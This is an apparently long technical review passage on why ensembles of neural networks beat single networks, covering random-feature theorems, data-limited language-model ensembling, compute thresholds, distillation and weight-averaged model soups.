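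The other test concerned effective robustness, which means doing better on shifted data than a model's accuracy on ordinary data would predict. Suppose single networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary images get 70% on shifted ones, those with 95% get 76%, and the rest lie on the line between. An ensemble with 92% accuracy on ordinary images should then get 72.4% on shifted ones. If it gets 75%, it has effective robustness, but if it gets 72.4%, it is more robust than its members only because it is more accurate in general.

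Abe and colleagues fitted lines relating networks' performance on ordinary images to their performance on shifted ones, using 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles of four networks followed the same lines. When the researchers fitted separate lines to ensembles and single networks, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They also found no advantage for ensembles in negative log-likelihood (NLL), Brier score or calibration, even when the ensembles mixed architectures. The gains that Ovadia and colleagues measured on corrupted images are real, but a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would probably show them too.

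Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, because a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train.

### Why many random-feature networks resemble one wide one

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a mathematical reason for the match. They study random-feature regressors, which are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the outgoing weights, aᵢ:

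f(x) = Σ aᵢφᵢ(x), with i running from 1 to h

Here φᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i. The regressor is overparameterised if it has more units than training examples (h > n). It can then fit the data exactly in many ways, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared outgoing weights. The theorem states that the average of infinitely many such regressors equals, at every input, a single regressor with infinitely many units.

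A single training example (x₁, y₁) is enough to show the argument. The trained network predicts

f(x) = y₁ × Σ φᵢ(x₁)φᵢ(x) / Σ φᵢ(x₁)²

Let k(x,x′) be the average of φ(x)φ(x′) over random units. As h grows, the ratio approaches b = k(x₁,x)/k(x₁,x₁), so the infinitely wide network predicts by₁. For a finite network, we can write each φᵢ(x) as bφᵢ(x₁) + eᵢ. The choice of b ensures that the product φᵢ(x₁)eᵢ is zero on average. Substituting gives

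f(x) = by₁ + y₁ × Σ φᵢ(x₁)eᵢ / Σ φᵢ(x₁)²

The first term is the prediction of the infinitely wide network, and the second varies from one random network to the next. If the second term is zero on average, an infinite ensemble makes the same prediction, by₁. The full proof uses matrices to extend this argument to n examples.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- All members train on the same data, without a ridge penalty (weight decay on the outgoing weights).
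- The random features do not have heavy tails, so extreme values are rare.
- The features almost surely allow an exact fit once h is at least n. ReLU units can violate this, but smooth approximations to them satisfy it.

These assumptions are not quite enough. The proof relies on the second term averaging to zero because φᵢ(x₁)eᵢ does, but this doesn't follow, since φᵢ(x₁) also appears in the denominator. Suppose φᵢ(x₁) is 1 or 2 with equal probability, φᵢ(x) is its square, and y₁ = 1. The infinitely wide network predicts 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. Networks with two units predict 1, 1.8, 1.8 or 2 with equal probability, so an infinite ensemble of them predicts 1.65. With 100 units per network, the gap between the ensemble and the infinitely wide network shrinks to about 0.002.

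The equality is therefore exact if eᵢ averages zero at every value of φᵢ(x₁), as it does for Gaussian features. Otherwise it is an approximation that improves with width. This is enough to explain why, in simulations by Dern and colleagues, the average of 10,000 networks of 200 units was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide network.

Dern and colleagues show that, with a small ridge penalty λ, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide network differ by at most a constant times λ. They also conclude that if the average of many networks is the infinitely wide network, the variance between members measures how far a typical member is from that network. The variance therefore predicts what adding units would change, which fits the correlations that Abe and colleagues found.

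### The same number of units, split or together

We can train only finitely many networks, so the practical comparison is between an ensemble of M networks with h units each and one network with Mh units. If both have the same expected prediction, they can differ only in variance. For Gaussian features, the variance of one network with h units is proportional to 1/(h − n − 1), so the ensemble's variance is proportional to 1/[M(h − n − 1)] and the large network's to 1/(Mh − n − 1).

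With 12 training examples, an ensemble of four 200-unit networks has 5% higher variance than one 800-unit network. An ensemble of four 20-unit networks has 2.4 times the variance of one 80-unit network. Splitting the units raises the variance much more when each member can only just fit the data than when it has far more units than there are examples.

For other features, Dern and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference between the two predictions. Part of that limit stays the same size however wide the networks are, so it does not prove that the difference disappears. Their experiments support the claim better. In a test on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices, ensembles of ordinary trained networks did about as well as single networks with the same number of weights. But two ensembles trained from different starts made more similar errors than two large single networks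 did, which did not fit the theory. Dern and colleagues suspect that training the large networks was less stable.

In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) add a ridge penalty and tune it separately for each ensemble size. Treating the features as Gaussian, they prove that if the total number of features is fixed, the error rises with the number of members, so one large model is always best. Averaging M members divides the variance between them by M, but a member with fewer features predicts worse, and averaging does not fully compensate for this. When every member is overparameterised, splitting raises the error only slightly, because the error depends almost entirely on the total number of features. When members have fewer features than there are examples, splitting can raise the error much more.

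### Fixed budgets for networks that learn their features

Both theories fix the features before training begins. With fixed features, Allen-Zhu and Li had also found that one model trained on all the features beats an average of separate models. With ordinary ResNets, they found that the average does better, so the theorems can't answer the question for networks that learn their features.

The match between four ResNet-18 networks and one wide network doesn't settle the question either, because Abe and colleagues matched them on score rather than size. Dern and colleagues describe the wide network as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so the wide network would have about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18, and four times as many as the ensemble.

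Older experiments at fixed budgets often favoured ensembles. Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) reported that ensembles of smaller image classifiers could be more accurate than one large classifier while using fewer operations per prediction, and that this advantage grew with model size. Lobacheva and colleagues (2020) found that several medium-sized networks could beat one large network with the same total number of weights. They described the loss of an ensemble of M networks by a power law,

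L(M) = L∞ + c/M^μ

where L∞ is the limit for an infinitely large ensemble, and c and μ are constants fitted to the data. According to Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, μ was about 0.8 in those image experiments, and curves fitted to at most four members accurately predicted the loss of 64.

The answer also depends on whether the test uses the task the networks were trained on. In Zhang and Bottou's experiments, a network with as many weights as four ordinary networks nearly matched the joined features of those four on ImageNet, which it was trained on, but did far worse on iNaturalist. Yunis later found the same pattern: joined features from randomly started networks transferred much better than those of a single network with more weights. Abe and colleagues tested only the original classes, where this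 difference is small.

### Language models with too little text

The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025). They expect this situation to become common because the compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows only about 3%. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

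The usual approach to scarce text is to repeat it and enlarge the model, but both eventually made the loss rise. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the customary value. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with size, following the curve

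loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. The limit of 3.43 nats per token is the projected loss of an infinitely large single model.

The researchers also trained several models of 300 million weights with different random seeds and averaged their logits. As the number of members, M, increased, the loss fell towards a lower limit of 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/M. Three members were enough to beat the projected limit for single models. Large ensembles did better when their members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than is best for a single model. These settings made each member overfit more but improved the average, and the limit fell to 3.27. Finally, the researchers let both the number of members and the size of each member grow.

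| Recipe | What grows | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customary weight decay | Nothing (best model found) | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay | Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| 300-million-weight members, tuned singly | Number of members | 3.34 |
| 300-million-weight members, tuned for averaging | Number of members | 3.27 |
| Members tuned for averaging | Number and size of members | 3.17 |

All the figures except the first are projected limits. Members also have to be large enough. The limit for ensembles of models with 150 million weights was worse than the limit for single models.

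Kim and colleagues converted these losses into data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the customary recipe would need to reach the same loss. It was 2.29 at the limit for single models and 5.17 at the joint limit. The advantage was similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text.

They also tested the method on Llama 3.2, an openly available model with 3 billion weights that had already learned from much more text. They trained copies of it on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. Ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens in the collection gave 39.2%. This compares ensembling with training on more data, not with using a larger model.

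### How much of this rests on extrapolation

The limit of 3.43 for single models comes from fitting three constants to only four model sizes. The extrapolation is short in terms of loss, because the curve puts the model with 1.4 billion weights at 3.47, only 0.04 above the limit. In a check with three random seeds, the estimated limits varied by at most 0.02, much less than the gap of 0.09 between 3.43 and 3.34.

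A comparison at nearly equal size needs no limit at all. Four members with 300 million weights each have 1.2 billion in total and reach a loss of about 3.37, a tenth of a nat lower than the single model with 1.4 billion. The ensemble also costs slightly less to run, since the cost of a prediction is roughly proportional to the number of weights. (A single 300-million-weight model can imitate an ensemble of eight such members and keep most of its gain at an eighth of the running cost.)

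The joint limit of 3.17 is much less certain. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in the number of members for each of four model sizes, then fitted another curve to the four limits. They also chose the settings for these ensembles by a rule of thumb (twice the passes and half the weight decay) because a full search would have taken too much compute. The 5.17-fold data efficiency depends on this limit.

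Without any such limit, the best ensemble trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, had a data efficiency of 3.75, compared with 2.09 for the best single model. The ensemble has five times as many weights, so this isn't an equal-size comparison, but 3.75 is also well above the 2.29 projected for a single model of any size. Measurements therefore provide most of the support for the claim that ensembles do better when text is scarce, but not for estimates of how large their advantage would eventually be.

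### Missing features or too much variance?

Kim and colleagues suggest that different members of an ensemble learn different features, each set sufficient to fit the text, as in the multi-view theory of Allen-Zhu and Li. Even a wide network may stop learning features once it has enough to fit the text. This would explain why language models depart from the random-feature theorems, and also why members that overfit more make a better ensemble. But lower loss is not direct evidence about which features the members learned. Ruben and colleagues also cite experiments in which deep networks that learned their features gained more from size than from ensembling.

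*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026), a follow-up, offers a different explanation, based on variance. Yang, Miao and Bordelon studied random-feature models trained repeatedly on the same examples. As in the earlier formula for correlated errors, they split the expected squared error of an ensemble of M models into a part that all members share and a part that varies between members and shrinks as 1/M. For models with exactly as many features as training examples, and no label noise or ridge penalty, they found that the varying part of each member's error eventually grows with the square root of training time, while the shared part stays bounded. Averaging shrinks the part that grows, so an ensemble can train for longer than a single model should.

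Language models behaved similarly. On 100 million tokens, the best number of passes over the data rose roughly as M^0.27, where M is the number of models in the ensemble, so an ensemble of four should train for about 1.45 times as many passes as a single model. The gap between the ensemble's loss and the limit for an infinite ensemble shrank roughly as 1/M.

In one simulation of random-feature models, Yang and colleagues began with a model that had half as many features as examples. With a large compute budget, adding more models of that size worked better than widening the single model until it had as many features as examples. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ruben and colleagues, which assumes a tuned ridge penalty. Without one, a model is especially prone to overfitting when it has as many features as examples, so the single model had been widened to about the worst possible size.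 An ensemble can therefore predict better than a larger single model even with fixed features, if the single model has too little regularisation.

### How much would better regularisation close the gap?

The same concern applies to the language-model comparison by Yang and colleagues. They compared an ensemble of four models, each with 85 million weights, with a single model twice as wide, which had as many weights as the four together. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 nats lower. Across other sizes, and against deeper as well as wider models, the advantage was 0.12 to 0.20 nats. Each comparison used the same training budget and took the lowest validation loss reached during training, so the single models could stop early, but every model trained with zero weight decay.

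Comparing an ensemble with a poorly regularised large model probably exaggerates the benefit of averaging, because weight decay may have given some of the same gain. Kim and colleagues found that larger models need more weight decay, 3.2 at 1.4 billion weights compared with 0.8 at 150 million. In their table, better regularisation lowers the loss by 0.32 nats, from 3.75 to 3.43, and ensembling lowers it by at most another 0.26.

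Even the tuned limit of 3.43 applies to only one training recipe. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a second penalty to models that already had strong weight decay. The method also trains the model to predict the next token after randomly masking some of the preceding text, which makes passages harder to memorise. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 3.347 to 3.317, but the gain was only about 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights. Xu and colleagues estimate that adding the penalty helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

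Losses from different setups aren't directly comparable, but a gain of 0.03 is about a third of the gap between Kim and colleagues' limits of 3.43 for a single model and 3.34 for ensembles. Better regularisation could therefore bring the single-model limit closer to the ensemble limit. But it might also improve the ensemble's members, and then the gap would remain.

### When compute is the limit

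Kim and colleagues ignored the cost of training, but most people have to decide how to spend a fixed budget. Baron and colleagues fitted a law for this, using text collections of 25 to 400 million tokens and models of 30 to 398 million weights. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination of model size, data size and number of passes. The law adds a gain from ensembling to a formula for the loss of single models:

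gain = G × (1 − 1/M)^μ

G is the largest possible gain, which depends on the model size, the amount of text and the number of passes. If μ = 1, two members give half of G and four give three quarters.

The researchers then searched for the cheapest way to reach each loss. Small budgets should go to a larger model and more passes. Beyond a certain point, both of these level off and nearly all additional compute should go to more members. For U tokens of text, an ensemble of two becomes worthwhile at roughly

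1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9

arithmetic operations, and an ensemble of three at about 3.4 times that budget.

For 100 million tokens, the rule above gives a threshold of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for using two members. An earlier recipe, with fixed settings and no ensembling, reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and did worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 at the same budget. That budget is below the threshold for an ensemble, so the improvement came from better settings. At 10²⁰ operations, where the rule gives three members, the new recipe's loss was below 3.20.

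Single models with the tuned settings also began to get worse at large budgets. Baron and colleagues suspect the cause was extrapolating the recipe to much larger models or many more passes than they had tested. Better settings at that scale might raise the threshold for ensembling.

The threshold is far above the compute normally used for training. When text is plentiful, a common rule is to train for one pass with 20 tokens per weight. For 100 million tokens, that means a model of 5 million weights and about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. An ensemble becomes a better use of compute than one model only at about 7,000 times as many operations. If the formula also held for a trillion tokens, far beyond the range tested, the threshold would be about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, or 3,000 times the number under the common rule.

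## Can one network hold what the average knows?

An ensemble may beat a single network because no network of the members' size can make the averaged predictions, or because such a network exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. (A larger network can always make them, because it can run all the members side by side and average their outputs.) One way to find out is to train a single network of the members' size to imitate the ensemble, a method called distillation.

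### Training a student on the ensemble's answers

The ensemble is the teacher and the new network is the student. In the standard form, which Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, describe, distillation has four steps:

1. Train the members on the labels as usual, then freeze their weights.
2. Run each training input through every member and average the predicted probabilities.
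3. Convert the averages to logits and divide them by a temperature τ, which is usually above 1 and makes the probabilities more even.
4. Train the student from its own random start to reproduce these softened probabilities when its logits are also divided by τ.

The loss for one input is

α × (NLL of the true label) − (1 − α) × τ² × Σ t_c ln s_c

where t_c and s_c are the softened probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class c. The number α sets how much the labels count, and with α = 0 the student learns only from the teacher. The second part is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

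In the toy case, the ensemble gave the photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. A student trained only on these probabilities (α = 0) should learn to give "cat" 0.7. Training on the label would push that probability towards 1. At a temperature of τ = 2, the targets become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely classes have more influence on the student.

### Why softer targets can teach more features

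Allen-Zhu and Li use their multi-view theory to explain what these small probabilities add. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a car, with a headlight that looks faintly like a cat's eye. A network that recognises cats only by their ears gives "cat" a score of zero. It already classifies the photograph correctly, so training on the label barely changes it. But some of the ensemble's members detect eyes, so the ensemble gives "cat" a small positive score, and a student can reproduce that score only by learning to detect eyes too.

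They proved that, for their idealised data, a student the same size as one ensemble member has an error of at most 0.001μ, like the ensemble, while ordinary training on labels leaves an error of about 0.5μ. In this setting, a single network can therefore represent the better solution, but training on labels does not find it.

They also proved a result for self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. The student is already trained when it starts learning to match the teacher, which was trained from a different random start, so it in effect combines an ensemble of two networks. If each network misses a given feature with probability ½, both miss it with probability ¼, and the error falls to about 0.25μ.

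The table shows their test accuracies on CIFAR-100. The number after ResNet-28 is the network's width relative to the standard design. The single fixed-feature model is the best of ten.

| Model | Single | Self-distilled | Distilled from ten | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 84.7% |
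| Fixed features | 31.9% | 27.6% | 31.4% | 38.3% |

Distillation failed for the models with fixed features, because a student with fixed features can't learn the ensemble's features. Ordinary networks can learn them, and students trained from their ensembles kept 40% to 72% of the ensemble's gain.

The experiments fit the theory only loosely. Self-distillation alone produced two thirds to nine tenths of the students' improvement, so most of it did not depend on having ten teachers. The theory also implies that averaging several distilled students should bring no gain, since each would already have learned every feature. Averaging ten ResNet-34 students still raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 points for ordinary networks.

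### Distilling language models

Kim and colleagues distilled eight language models of 300 million weights into one model of the same size, using text generated by the eight models rather than their output probabilities. They generated about 10 billion tokens by sampling without a prompt, then trained a new model from scratch on nine batches of generated text for each batch of real text. Sampling from the eight models individually worked better than sampling from their averaged logits.

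The student reached a loss of 3.36 nats per token, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble that taught it and 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained model of its size. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model. Its loss was also below 3.43, the projected limit for single models as their size increases, and it did as well as an ensemble of four models.

Self-distillation also worked surprisingly well. A single teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.43. A better teacher, with a loss of 3.57, produced a student with almost the same loss, 3.44. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have had the same loss as the teacher, so the improvement must have come from something other than copying. The student needed real text to improve on its teacher. With equal amounts of training, a half-and-half mixture of real and generated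 text gave a loss of 3.44, but generated text alone gave 4.07, worse than the teacher.

Kim and colleagues suggest Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, that the student learns some features from the real text and others from its teacher. The generated text may also make the real text harder to memorise. Either way, one teacher gave about two thirds of the eight-teacher student's advantage over ordinary training, and the rest came only with the ensemble.

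The student trained on about ten times as many tokens as the best ordinary model, but all the generated text came from models trained only on the same 200 million real tokens. Kim and colleagues had tuned the ordinary model's number of passes over the real text, so repeating that text more would not have closed the gap. A model with 300 million weights can therefore represent a much better solution than ordinary training finds.

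### Students rarely copy their teachers closely

A student can score nearly as well as its teacher and still make different predictions. Stanton and colleagues used five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher and one ResNet-56 as the student. On CIFAR-100, even the best training recipe produced students that gave the teacher's label on only 86% of test images. Students of a different ensemble often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, which suggests that much of the agreement came from student and teacher both being right.

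Larger students did hardly any better, so size did not seem to be the problem. Stanton and colleagues then trained a student with the same design as its teacher, a single ResNet-20, so the teacher's own weights would have given complete agreement. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes.

Next, they started the student part of the way along the line from random weights to the teacher's final weights. When it started a quarter of the way along, the student settled in a different basin and still disagreed with the teacher on many images. When it started three eighths of the way along, it reached the teacher's basin and agreed almost completely. Starting from the teacher's original random weights did not help. Gradient descent had failed to find a solution that was known to exist, namely the teacher's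 final weights. This doesn't prove that one network could copy an ensemble exactly.

Copying a teacher more closely can make a student network less accurate. When the teacher was a single network, adding artificial images to the training set increased the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher. With a teacher made up of three networks, both agreement and accuracy rose.

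Later studies differ on how much a student's agreement with its teachers matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between agreement and gains. Students evidently do more than inherit the ensemble's predictions. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared a small language model with its two teachers on a test of keeping track of objects in a text. When the training text had 10 million words, the student scored 37.1 and the averaged teachers 25.2. With 37 million words, the teachers scored about five points higher than the student when the models were given more context.

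*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning. It proves that a single model can learn from the reasoning that a majority vote of several models produces on new prompts, and that its error shrinks with more data at the same rate as the ensemble's. But the proof assumes that training finds the model that best fits this reasoning, and the student networks that Stanton and colleagues trained failed at this step.

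### Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models

Averaging weights also turns several networks into one, without further training. It works best when their weights are close together. For example, a one-unit network might output v × max(0, wx). If one copy has w = 1 and v = 1 and another has w = 0.8 and v = 1.2, their outputs for x = 1 are 1 and 0.96, which average to 0.98. The network with averaged weights outputs 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, almost the same. If the weights were twice as far apart, the difference between the two methods would grow from 0.01 to 0.04.

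Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, applied this to copies of one pretrained model that they had fine-tuned with different settings. Such copies usually stay in the same basin, and the researchers call their weight average a soup. For two models with equal shares, they derived the approximation

loss of the soup − loss of the ensemble ≈ ⅛(V − C)

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models. It is positive where the loss is bowl-shaped, and a positive C lowers the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. V measures how much the two models' logits differ, weighting each class by the probability the soup gives it. V always raises the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's, but the effect is small if the models are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation predicted the measured differences well, except for models fine-tuned with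 a very high learning rate, which had moved far from the pretrained weights.

Averaging every copy can reduce accuracy if some are in other basins, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend a greedy soup. They sort the copies by validation accuracy and add them one at a time, keeping each copy only if the soup's validation accuracy doesn't fall. The table compares greedy soups with greedily chosen ensembles for two image models. CLIP was pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and ViT-G, which is much larger, on labelled photographs. The shifted score is an average over five test sets, including sketches and objects in unusual positions.

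| Method | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted | ViT-G, ImageNet | ViT-G, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% | 90.7% | 84.4% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 85.0% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

The CLIP ensemble was more accurate on ordinary images, but both soups did better on shifted ones. This may be because fine-tuning can damage a model's performance on unfamiliar data, and the average of several fine-tuned copies tends to lie closer to the pretrained weights than the copies do.

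Ensembles improved calibration, but the soups did not. An ensemble may therefore still be worth the extra computation if the predicted probabilities matter as well as the labels.

Wortsman and colleagues also compared soups with distillation. They used three copies of CLIP fine-tuned with different data augmentation. On ImageNet, the best copy reached 79.1% accuracy, a student distilled from all three reached 79.8%, and the soup and the ensemble both reached 80.2%. The student needed about as much training as the three copies together, whereas the soup needed no extra training.

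### Where averaging weights fails

Separately pretrained models usually can't be merged by averaging their weights. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two language models trained from different starts, the merged model scored 35.4% on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33%. Averaging the predictions of two such models gave 60.4%. Reordering the units before averaging the weights helps, but not always enough. For two small language models in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, reordering by weight matching reduced the loss barrier from 4.35 to 1.57.

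Sharing random starting weights is not always enough either. Wortsman and colleagues cite experiments in which two ImageNet networks started with identical weights but saw the examples in different orders. Averaging their trained weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the networks also shared the early part of training, averaging their weights did not reduce accuracy. Pretraining provides a long period of shared training.

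Even so, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) notes that fine-tuned language models can end up in different basins, like the BERT copies that disagreed about word order. Wortsman and colleagues tested five language models on four text tasks. In all 20 combinations, averaging all 32 copies did worse than using the best copy, sometimes far worse, but greedy soups beat the best copy in 10 of them. The copies were fine-tuned with a wide range of learning rates, which may explain many of the failures.

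More recent results for language models depend on how similarly the copies were trained. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. A soup of the eight scored an average of 41.3% on the mathematics tests, slightly above the ensemble's 40.6%, and took an eighth of the computation to run. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports that averaging models saved at different points of one pretraining run, much as SWA does, lowers the validation loss.

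*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining ten copies of a language model with 2.8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on a different group of tasks. Across 256 tasks, averaging the copies' predictions gave a lower loss than averaging their weights, even though loss was low along the straight lines between the weights of pairs of copies. Choosing a different mixture of weights for each input worked better still. A single model distilled from an ensemble in which each copy's share of the average was tuned also did slightly better than averaging the ten copies' predictions equally.

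### What training on the labels misses

Soups and distilled students are single networks of ordinary size, and they often predict better than any network of that size that the same researchers trained directly. So for networks that learn their features, much of the ensemble's advantage comes from the limits of training, not from limits on what one network can represent. Nobody has shown that the limits of training explain the whole advantage. The student trained by Kim and colleagues still had a slightly higher loss than its teachers, and it is unclear whether better training would remove the difference.

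Finding these solutions usually takes several training runs, so distillation and model soups mainly save computation at prediction time. Self-distillation needs only one teacher, but training the student takes a second run.

A distilled student's prediction also can't show whether the members disagreed, even if it copies their average perfectly. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the student learns to answer 0.6, the same answer it would learn if both members gave 0.6.
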